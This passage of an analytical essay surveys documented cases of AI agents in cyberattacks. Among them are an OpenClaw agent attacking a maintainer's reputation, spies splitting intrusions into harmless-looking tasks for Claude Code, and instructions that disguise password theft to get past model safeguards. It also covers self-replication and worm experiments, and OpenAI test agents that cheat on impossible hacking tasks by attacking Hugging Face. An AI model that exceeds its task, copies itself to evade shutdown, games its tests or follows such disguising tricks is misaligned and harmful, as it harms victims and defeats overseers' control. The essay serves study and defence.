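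Sharma calls this the only defence that held, but by his own account the project had another. It had restricted the reviewer's tools so that Claude could read proposals and post comments but not change files. If the injection had fooled Claude, Claude could have posted the false approval but not defaced the page. Two refusals are encouraging but too few to show how often a reviewer would catch such an attack. If the profile was accurate, both the attacker and the reviewer ran on Anthropic's models.

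Datadog's staff deployed fixes within nine hours, and Aqua Security removed the vulnerable job. GitHub took down the attacker's account, as InfoQ (2026) reported in March. The last known attack was on 2 March, ten days after the account first appeared. Pillar Security warned that thousands of other projects still had the same faulty settings.

### Milder goals and larger effects than ChaosGPT

The stated aims of these agents were a poor guide to the harm they did. ChaosGPT's operator asked it to destroy humanity, and it produced two tweets. MJ Rathbun's operator asked it to fix bugs, but it attacked a man's reputation. Hackerbot-claw's profile described its work as security research, but it crippled a widely used security tool. Evil, whose stated aim was closest to ChaosGPT's, is not known to have done any damage.

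Better models explain part of this. The narrower goals probably helped too, because it is easier to see how to start fixing bugs or looking for 47 kinds of flaw than how to start ending humanity. Both agents also worked on a site that takes proposals from strangers and runs some of their code automatically, whereas ChaosGPT had no comparable route to a nuclear weapon. These cases became known because something went wrong, so they do not show how often OpenClaw agents cause trouble. They also do not cover the criminals and states that use similar tools deliberately.

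Shambaugh argues that no central actor can shut down OpenClaw agents, since the software is already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. This is true of the software itself, but a company that provides a commercial model can still cut off an agent's access to it, as OpenAI could have done with ChaosGPT. MJ Rathbun's operator weakened that control by switching between models from several companies, so that none of them saw everything the agent was doing.

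### Finding the operators

Nobody has publicly named the operator of MJ Rathbun or of hackerbot-claw. Moltbook required only an account on X, which did not have to be verified, and running OpenClaw at home requires no registration. Even where Moltbook's database linked an agent to an owner, someone else might have used the site's security hole to write the agent's posts.

Despite public appeals, a volunteer's help with the activity data and worldwide press coverage, Shambaugh learned the operator's story only because the operator chose to tell it. The GitHub record could show when the agent was working but not whose computer it was running on. Shambaugh later found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. He has called for rules linking agents to the people who run them.

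The attacks on GitHub left more traces: two cryptocurrency addresses, a web domain and an account that published its own results. The security companies did not identify anyone from these. Shambaugh says it is impossible in practice to find out whose computer an agent runs on, which is nearly true for a victim who has only public evidence. GitHub, the domain's registrar and the model companies may hold connection or payment records that would narrow the search, but a volunteer maintainer cannot demand to see them.

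## Agents directed by criminals and states

Unlike a hobbyist who leaves an agent running to see what happens, criminals and spies want money, passwords or secrets. An agent that raises an alarm or reports a theft it never made is a liability, so criminals and spies have to decide which choices to leave to it. Investigators have described four campaigns from 2025 and 2026 whose operators gave their agents progressively more freedom, but the confirmed results did not increase with it. The agents did best where people had chosen the targets or the method beforehand.

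### Spies who approved each new stage

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) counts "a handful" of confirmed intrusions among about 30 targets, which included technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers.

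The operators entered a target, and a scaffold they had built split the attack into small technical jobs and handed these to separate sessions of Claude. The operators claimed to work for security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Each job looked legitimate by itself, much as ChaosGPT's web searches had.

Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them and checked that it would work. It wrote up its findings, and a person decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. People also decided whether to use stolen passwords to move deeper into the network, and which data to take. Between these decisions, Claude worked out which passwords opened which systems, copied databases and sorted the contents by their value to a spy.

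Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace of requests, which peaked at several per second, and on the large amount of stolen data the model took in compared with the little text it produced. In one of Anthropic's two examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours emptying a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If the low figures in each example belong together and so do the high ones, the operator supplied 3–5% of the combined time. That is less than the 10–20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people, perhaps because the larger figure includes choosing targets and starting each campaign.

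However, the number of hours an operator spends is a poor measure of their control, because an operator who takes two minutes to decide whether to break into a government agency has still made the most important decision.

The operators also had a practical reason to stay involved, because Claude made things up. It claimed to have passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Someone had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

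Over ten days Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations. Outsiders can check very little of its report, which names no victims, does not explain the attribution to China and contains no technical traces that would help another company recognise the same attacker. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so it does not know what the group did with other models. It found signs that the operators had handed their access to other teams, so some of the spying may have continued after the bans.

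### A theft planned and run in six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, investigated a break-in at an organisation's cloud service. The intruder, probably a criminal after money, had set up several agents in the service. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the intruder used them to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours.

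The agents scanned for vulnerable systems, fixed problems as they arose and switched between internet addresses without human intervention. They collected thousands of other organisations' credentials. Because they worked from the first victim's cloud, their traffic came from legitimate addresses and was harder to recognise as an attack.

The published accounts mention no approval steps like GTG-1002's. The criminal's part was to get into the cloud service, decide what to steal and give the agents their instructions. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the agents followed playbook files prepared in advance. The six hours may therefore exclude the time spent writing those files and breaking into the cloud service.

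Mass credential theft suits an unsupervised agent because even one success in a hundred attempts gives the thief a password to sell. A spy who wants access to one particular ministry cannot simply move on to another target. The case is good evidence that agents can carry out a known kind of theft quickly. The damage is harder to judge because reports of the case do not name the model, give the number of organisations that lost credentials or describe what the criminal did with the stolen credentials.

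### An agent that chose its own targets

Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw much more of its case because the agent made a mistake. The operator, a Chinese speaker based in the city of Zhuhai, sent the agent orders through the messaging app Telegram. In response to one order, the agent started a file server in the operator's home folder, which exposed the whole folder to the internet. Unit 42 found target lists, passwords for AI services and logs of the agent's sessions there.

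The agent used a free scaffold called Hermes Agent and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The log of one session, from 7 May 2026, contains an initial task from the operator and no later instructions. The agent first tried a publicly known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84 copies of Langflow online and identified one vulnerable version, but the attack failed because of how the owner had set up Langflow.

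The agent then decided that Langflow was not worth more effort. It compared ten families of software by how many copies were online, and searched for recently published attack code. It chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, of which it found 25,209 copies in China. It sampled about 100 of their addresses, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack required a page that anyone could use without logging in, which none of the three had. The agent did no better with more than 50 further targets, and the log ends without a break-in.

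The operator had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers in separate attacks. One target, a government body in Malaysia, came under attack over several days. Unit 42's total of more than 460 attempted targets includes both the agent's and the operator's.

Some summaries missed this distinction. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) describes a largely autonomous campaign that ended with the theft of login data from three compromised systems, but Unit 42 lists those thefts as manual. Despite its title, *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from the university security centre UT Austin RSOC, correctly separates the agent's actions from the manual ones and states that the agent compromised nothing.

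AI may still have played a part in the activity described as "manual". The operator had given Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, access to folders of attack code, but no record of the conversations survived. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

Unit 42 plausibly argues that the agent failed narrowly, since it would have got into systems with weaker settings. Its claim that the agent did "hundreds of hours" of targeting work in minutes is harder to accept, because security researchers have long used ordinary scripts to check software versions, and this agent checked only about 40 addresses. The campaign was probably cheap, as it relied on free software and public attack code, but Unit 42 gives no cost. The victim count may be too low, because the operator had deleted a list of other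 machines attacked in bulk.

### Permission for 100,000 steps

Researchers at the security company Symantec discovered the least supervised of the four agents, known as Skynet, through a honeypot, a decoy system that records what attackers do. They had made the honeypot look like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, Skynet's scaffold tried to use it as the agent's AI model and sent it the agent's full instructions. Infosecurity Magazine covered Symantec's report on the instructions in October.

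The instructions listed about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent could look for targets, break in, steal databases and passwords, install software that mines cryptocurrency for the operator, and reinfect machines it had lost. The operator supplied the goal and the tools and left the rest to the model. The instructions described password theft as ordinary software development to get past the safety controls of commercial models.

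Symantec's honeypot did not execute any of the tools, so the evidence shows only what somebody designed the agent to do. The 100,000 steps are a limit the operator set, not a count of steps taken. Nobody has published a number of victims or identified the operator. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but that figure covers all its visitors.

Skynet also might not have been able to run for close to 100,000 steps, because an agent that uses whatever model it finds may end up with a weak one. Although Symantec saw no new techniques in the instructions, it was concerned that a single agent had combined many old ones, so that an operator would need less skill to use them.

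### Why attackers steal their models

Skynet depended on LLMjacking, which means running a language model at someone else's expense through an unprotected server or a stolen key, the password that lets software use a paid AI service. LLMjacking gives attackers free computing power, and it also weakens the most direct control over a malicious agent, the model company's ability to cut it off.

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an incident in which a network of hijacked computers used leaked credentials to call language models millions of times in about 24 hours. It also reports cases in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and the worst reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse.

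Unprotected servers are easy to find. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a researcher who put a fake AI server online. A public search service for internet-connected devices listed it within three hours, and an hour later visitors started probing what it could do. Over the next month it received more than 113,000 requests, 23% of them attempts to find AI systems to exploit.

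LLMjacking hides the operator because the model company sees the victim's account, name and payment details. If the model runs on a stranger's server, there may be no company that sees the requests. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* records an attempt from March 2026 in which someone sent an exposed server the instructions for an attack agent, telling it to take at least 2,000 steps without asking permission. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* adds that the agent's target was a real French shopping website. Even with a hijacked model, the scaffold has to contact the target from somewhere, and the operator must disguise that connection separately, as the six-hour thief did by working from a victim's cloud.

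Anthropic could interrupt GTG-1002 by closing its accounts. If an agent runs on a stolen key, closing the account cuts off the paying customer whose key was stolen, and the agent can continue with the next key on its list. An open-weight model on an unprotected server has no account to close. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes groups that avoid bans without stolen keys, by automatically registering new accounts and using up one free trial after another.

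Stolen keys for AI services are plentiful. Google found one server used to organise more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including such keys, and its files included a folder for OpenClaw, the scaffold behind MJ Rathbun. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* explains that other criminals run underground shops called "LLM mixers", which sell ready-to-use access by passing customers' requests through a pool of stolen credentials, at prices from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

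At those prices, the 73.1 million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy test would cost between about $7 and $1,830. AISI's run cost $168. The comparison is rough because the shops may not sell that model, but it suggests that some buyers pay more than the legitimate price, presumably for anonymity or for a model with its safeguards removed.

When an attacker steals access to a model, the owner can still cancel the key or secure the server. The millions of calls from the hijacked computers ended after someone revoked the credentials. A commercial model's safeguards also apply to requests made with a stolen key, which is why Skynet's instructions had to disguise what it was doing. However, defenders no longer have a single company that can reliably end the run.

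### What Google changed in November

In its September report, Google wrote that it had "not yet observed" criminals or spies using fully autonomous attack systems against real targets. Its next report, published on 16 November, made that statement partly out of date. Google had found an unprotected server with a group of agents called exploit_agent, which discovered and exploited vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop".

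Whenever the makers of popular web applications announced a patch, exploit_agent compared the old and new code to find the flaw, wrote an attack and launched it against sites that might not have installed the patch yet. The server also held data stolen from victims, and its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Some headlines went further than the finding. The text of Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* limits the claim to finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguished this from an intrusion in which agents handle every stage. Someone also had to set the system up. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* mentions a comment in Russian telling whoever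 was configuring it where to enter the keys for the models. Another comment called the project a "pilot".

It remains unclear how well exploit_agent worked. The server contained separate scripts for the stages after a break-in, and the press accounts do not establish whether the agents or a person stole the data. They also do not report how many websites the automated attacks breached.

The November report describes other groups using free agent programs that developers built for authorised security tests. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that the FBI issued an alert about one of these programs on 13 November. Attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology and other sectors. The FBI warned that it let people with little technical skill attack several targets at once.

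These programs find fairly simple vulnerabilities and leave recognisable traces, so Google says they "trade stealth for velocity" for now. Irregular found a similar weakness when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

GTG-1002 remains the most detailed public case involving a state-backed group. Google has since described several groups linked to China that were testing agents or building attack systems of their own. One tried to design such a system with Google's Gemini model, but Google disabled the group's accounts while it was still trying to build the system.

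### The dispute over autonomy

In July 2026 the cloud-security company Sysdig had made a stronger claim than Google's, reporting a ransomware operation that it named JadePuffer. *First Fully Autonomous AI Ransomware Campaign Raises the Stakes for Enterprise Cybersecurity* (Willing, 2026) relays Sysdig's description of an attack that agents ran from beginning to end. According to Slashdot's *AI Agent Executes 'First' End-To-End Ransomware Attack*, the agent broke into exposed systems, stole credentials, took over a company's working database and destroyed data.

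JadePuffer got in through Langflow, the program that Unit 42's agent had failed to break into, although it used a different flaw. This supports Unit 42's view that its agent could have succeeded against a weaker target. The evidence that the attack was fully autonomous is less conclusive. Sysdig found no sign that a person directed the attack while it was under way, but an operator may leave none, and somebody must have started the agent. Two months later, Google wrote that it had seen no fully autonomous attack system in use. Google may not have examined the case, or may have used a stricter standard.

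Much of the disagreement is about what counts as autonomous. Anthropic applied "autonomously" to a campaign with several human approvals, while Google used "without a human in the loop" for two stages of an attack. A person set the goal in every documented campaign, but people did not always choose the targets. GTG-1002's operators named them, while Unit 42's agent picked both the software and the addresses. The objection that people still choose the targets is therefore a good one for espionage but weaker for theft, since a thief who wants any working password does not need to choose whose.

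The sceptics' stronger argument is that the techniques are old. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared a year of AI-assisted attacks with a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. Anthropic says all 13,873 observations fitted existing categories, but the catalogue had no entry for an agent that directs an attack and changes course by itself. The security company Sophos (2026) likewise concludes that AI is changing the speed of intrusions more than their fundamentals.

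In May, Google reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw. Google had high confidence that AI had helped to find the flaw. The attack code was written like a textbook and included an invented severity score. Google alerted the software's maker and may have prevented the attack.

Old techniques are still dangerous if defenders cannot keep up with them. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat team, told Hindustan Times (*Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*) that attackers were mostly going after "known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale. IT-Administrator describes a campaign, probably using AI, that was attacking hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in print-management servers became public. An organisation that installs patches once a month would have been too late.

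Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell cybersecurity. Google promoted its own AI security service alongside the November findings, and Unit 42's report ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products. These companies gain customers when attackers seem formidable, which is a reason to discount phrases such as "fundamental shift" and unexplained estimates of the hours an agent saved.

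The companies' commercial interests are a weaker reason to doubt that the events happened. Anthropic had little to gain from reporting that spies had manipulated its model into breaking into government agencies, and Unit 42 would have had a stronger case for its products if the agent had succeeded. The FBI, which has no product to sell, confirms that attackers are using agents against real organisations. There is still no public case, with evidence that outsiders can check, in which an agent carried out every stage of an attack on a defended organisation without help.

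## Agents that copy themselves from machine to machine

OpenAI could have cut off ChaosGPT, as Anthropic did with the spies who were using Claude Code. A worm is harder to stop because its copies keep running after its author disappears. By late 2026 researchers had built AI agents that copied themselves across test networks much as worms do, though every experiment gave the agents help they might not have outside a laboratory.

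### What an agent would need to outlive its operator

To survive on its own, an agent would first need a way into someone else's machine. That machine would have to run a language model, which usually takes a graphics processor (GPU) with a large memory. The agent would then have to copy itself. A traditional worm only has to send a program, but an agent would have to get its model, scaffold and instructions running on an unfamiliar computer. The copies would need a continuing supply of computing time, stolen or paid for, and enough of them would have to survive attempts by the machines' owners to remove them.

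An agent could avoid moving a model by copying only its scaffold and calling a commercial model with a stolen key. The copies would be small, but they would all stop working when somebody cancelled the key. Pan, Dai and colleagues left closed models out of their tests in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) for a similar reason, because a copy that relies on OpenAI's server stops when OpenAI shuts the server down. To avoid this kind of shutdown, an agent has to copy its model's parameters, or weights, as well. For now, that means using an open-weight model, unless someone steals a closed one.

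METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, coined the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024), an early statement of the threat, describes how agents outside anyone's control might emerge, gather resources and cause harm. According to a short summary, PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of such agents. It nonetheless gave a specific replication threshold lower priority than tests of general autonomy and the ability to adapt. These positions are compatible because an agent able to survive by itself could probably do plenty of other harm, which general tests might reveal sooner.

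AI companies also stopped treating replication as a separate danger threshold. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's safety policy at first required stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously. Anthropic reduced this to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and in 2026 it removed replication from the thresholds that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

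AISI has tested the skills needed for self-replication separately, with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The best models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites that rent it out. They struggled to install copies on the machines and to keep their access. AISI cautioned that a model could pass every component task and still fail at the whole job. Air and colleagues report that AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that AISI never saw a model try to replicate spontaneously. A malicious operator could still instruct a model to replicate.

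### Copying without a break-in

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested only the copying step. They connected 32 open-weight models to the same simple scaffold and gave each agent ten attempts to replicate itself as a new running instance. Each agent received a login for a service that provided a container (an isolated section of a server) with a GPU ready to use. It had to transfer its model and scaffold there, install the supporting software and start everything. The researchers did not tell it the steps, and they deliberately left some necessary software off the list it could consult. An attempt succeeded if the copy ran independently and answered a greeting.

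Eleven of the 32 agents copied themselves at least once. The best two succeeded in 70% of their attempts. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to copy themselves more often, with a correlation of 0.69.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could complete only a few of the component tasks. Pan and colleagues suspect that these tests did not bring out the models' full abilities, but neither company had described its scaffolds in enough detail for anyone to check.

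In the Fudan group's first paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine out of ten attempts, but no model in the later study succeeded in more than seven. With only ten attempts per model, luck could easily explain the gap. The finding that ordinary open-weight models could sometimes do the installation is more reliable than the exact percentages.

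The Fudan agents did not have to break in, look for a suitable machine or avoid notice. Pan and colleagues also describe runs in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. The researchers built that scenario to see whether this could happen, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would.

### Breaking in first

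Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research also required the agent to break into the other machine. It had to attack a small web application, obtain a login to the machine behind it, copy a model to that machine and start the copy. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Agent's model | Model it installed | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
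|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 58% | 33% |

The best-known result is the rise in success rate from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The agents installed an open-weight Qwen model rather than copies of themselves, because outsiders cannot download Claude's weights. Opus 4 had already taken control of the target every time, so the improvement came from moving about 119 gigabytes of weights and getting the installed model to answer.

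Leaving out refusals makes little difference to the success rate of Opus 4.6, which refused in 4 of 40 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. The Qwen models also refused often, but inconsistently.

The Qwen models copied themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. Each copy launched the next attack, and the whole chain needed only a single instruction and took 2 hours 41 minutes.

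Air and colleagues report only one chain of this kind, and their other trials suggest that long chains would usually break. With the larger Qwen model, success rates were 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If these chances were independent, three copies in a row would succeed about once in a thousand tries. A real agent could retry after a failure, which would improve its odds considerably.

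The researchers gave each target one simple flaw and no defences, and left a login where the agent could find it. They also told the agent which machine to attack and made sure that the machine had a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines would probably be the main bottleneck on the real internet, where few servers have a GPU. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stresses that the models copied themselves because the researchers told them to, not because they had decided to. This is a good answer to fears of a spontaneous escape, but it is less reassuring about a malicious operator, who could give the same instruction.

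### A week in a simulated company

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Toronto and collaborators, describes a worm designed so that most copies could run without a GPU. The worm used an unnamed open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre GPU. It would install the model on any machine powerful enough to run it. On weaker devices it would install only the scaffold, which would send its requests to the model on a captured GPU machine.

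The team released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in a network of 33 virtual machines that included office servers, workstations and simulated smart devices. On average it correctly identified flaws on 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. Reports that it compromised 27 machines describe a single run, which the paper presents as an example. (The paper also puts the share of the network it took over at 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, which is the share of machines with identified flaws that the worm went on to take over.)

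More than half of the individual attacks failed, mostly because the small model wrote faulty code. The worm made up for this because several copies could try the same machine in different ways. It could also exploit flaws made public after its model's training ended, and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts once the scaffold supplied published information about them. Defenders have usually stopped worms by patching the few flaws that a worm's author chose, but an agent that can learn about new flaws does not depend on a fixed set.

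Guan and colleagues planted at least one flaw on every machine and installed no antivirus or active monitoring. On their website, they describe the network as a worst case because it had no internal barriers, and say that even basic ones would have limited the worm substantially. The agent was bad at copying itself during development, so the team wrote special tools for it. Using these tools, it copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over.

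The worm did not run on stolen computing power during the week-long runs. The team had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so a shared pool ran the model for all of them. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the agent installed both the model and a copy of the worm in 22 of 32 attempts. This is good evidence that the worm can install its own model, and the week-long runs are good evidence that it can spread, but the main experiment did not test the two together. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for a worm starting with one GPU.

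### Television boxes instead of a data centre

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on whether an agent that copies itself between machines would need data-centre hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter model among them, so each box did part of the calculation. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day.

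In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters set itself up on eight of nine types of hardware. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that copies could also learn from one another. When agents had notes from earlier attempts, their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones.

Anthropic tested the full copying cycle on eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for a television box, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices. No other open-weight model that Anthropic tried could complete the cycle without GLM-5.2 directing it. The researchers left the devices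 without passwords, so getting in took almost no skill. They did not test real security controls.

Even a small model that could manage the whole cycle would be slow. Anthropic estimates that at the speed of its television boxes, the 9-billion-parameter model would take 28 to 51 hours to set up on a new device, and the larger one 71 to 150 hours. Tom's Hardware points out that a traditional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

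The total computing power would also be modest. Anthropic gave the example of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million machines, mostly television boxes. A network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the divided model, but their combined output would roughly equal that of 40 data-centre GPUs. An attacker with money could more easily rent those GPUs, although their owner could switch them off.

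Anthropic expects models of around 30 billion parameters to have the skills needed to copy themselves by the end of 2026. It bases this on past improvement in a general index of AI capability, which may not track those particular skills. Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have expected serious trouble around the summer of 2027, but thought Anthropic might know more than him.

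Whether the forecast comes true depends partly on how much help the model gets. Palisade's Qwen3.6-27B was within the size limit when it copied itself across three continents in May, but it used data-centre GPUs and had its targets chosen for it. The Toronto worm also ran on a fairly small model, with tools that the researchers had written to make copying easier. Anthropic's scenario requires a small model that can repeat GLM-5.2's run and also fit on the cheap devices it infects, and neither result shows that this is possible. When Anthropic made the forecast, no model had done this in the company's own tests.

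ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, found Anthropic's results unsurprising and consistent with similar work. He cautioned that nobody had independently verified the results.

### Is it a worm, and is it new?

Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a 2017 study of the botnet Mirai, thinks "self-replicating" is a misleading name for what Anthropic showed. A worm puts a complete copy of itself on each machine, but a television box holding a fifteenth of a model cannot do anything alone. Bailey expects a real AI botnet to install a small program on each device that takes its instructions from elsewhere in the network.

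His description fits the television boxes and the weaker devices in the Toronto network, but not Palisade's chain, where every machine received the whole model, the scaffold and the original instructions. The difference may matter less to defenders than it seems, because if a hijacked device takes its orders from other hijacked devices, there is still no company that can turn the agent off.

Bailey also doubts that AI would let botnets do anything new. Mirai already ran on routers and cameras with different chips, but its operators had to adapt it to each kind of chip. AI could automate this work, though Bailey told Engadget that Anthropic had not demonstrated it "in a compelling way". He expects AI mainly to change "the economics between attackers and defenders".

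Guan and colleagues call their worm a fundamentally new threat, but their argument is largely economic too. Attackers have had to choose between tailoring an attack to one target, which takes skilled people a long time, and releasing a worm that reaches many machines but can break in in only a few ways. An agent could tailor its attacks to every machine it reaches. If it ran on stolen computers, each new victim would cost the attacker nothing extra. Bailey and the Toronto team therefore disagree more about the label than about the likely effect. Cheaper attacks can do a lot of damage, because an office that isn't worth a week of a skilled attacker's time could still be worth attacking for free.

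Given an attacker's budget, I think the stronger objection is that he could get much of this benefit without copying a model to other machines.

Attackers could use AI once, to help write an ordinary worm that is small and fast. GovAI, a research institute, examines this possibility in *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*. In a 2025 pilot survey, it asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters to suppose that AI had made the ability to develop elite attack code widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. These are opinions about a hypothetical, but the NotPetya worm of 2017 caused more than $10 billion in damage without any AI.

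A worm that carries a model would make more sense where its author cannot predict what it will find. Tom's Hardware suggests combining ordinary code for routine work with a model for unexpected situations, so that most infected machines would not need to run a model.

### Removing the copies

None of these experiments included a defender who hunted down the copies, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent could survive attempts to remove it. Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that surviving copies could divide up the work and reinfect cleaned machines. It also sometimes rewrote its own code to get past security controls. But the team gave it no means of hiding, and it left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for. It took about five days to reach half the network, which would give an alert defender time to respond.

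Air and colleagues are more pessimistic, noting that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median organisation needs ten days to detect an intruder. But the copying times come from undefended test machines, whereas the detection time comes from real companies, whose security would also slow the agent down. A transfer of 119 gigabytes also stands out on most networks, although it might go unnoticed at a company that moves AI models around every day.

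Household devices would be harder to clean. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, told Scripps News that owners cannot patch many of them and can only throw them away. Anthropic suggests that internet providers warn customers whose devices are infected and restrict their connections to a short list of safe sites, as some did against Mirai. It also points to the United Kingdom's ban on easily guessed default passwords. Bailey recommends installing patches, using good passwords and isolating devices from one another, all of which also work against traditional worms.

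No self-copying AI agent has been publicly confirmed in the wild. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had not yet seen a full rogue replicator, the Toronto worm never left its test network, and Kimwolf was a conventional botnet. Skynet was the criminal agent whose orders came closest to self-copying. It was told to reinfect machines it had lost, but nobody has reported that it installed its own model on a victim's machine. Chandrasekaran thinks people who use AI to improve their hacking are currently a bigger threat than AI systems that go rogue.

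## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face together, in the largest documented case of agents cooperating in an attack. Nobody had given them a destructive goal. OpenAI had set each agent a hacking exercise on a practice target, and the attack grew out of their attempts to cheat. The agents acted outside the scope of their task, as AISI's test agents did when they tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, but on a far larger scale.

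*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. There was too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and caught it making mistakes. Many of their counts are therefore estimates.

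### A test with impossible tasks

The exercise, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent must exploit it to fetch a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI uses the exercise to measure how well its models can hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block such work. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with a large enough budget to run for days. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on a research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

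Some tasks were impossible because the vulnerability did not offer a way in. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, which suggests that agents looked for help mainly when they could not succeed honestly.

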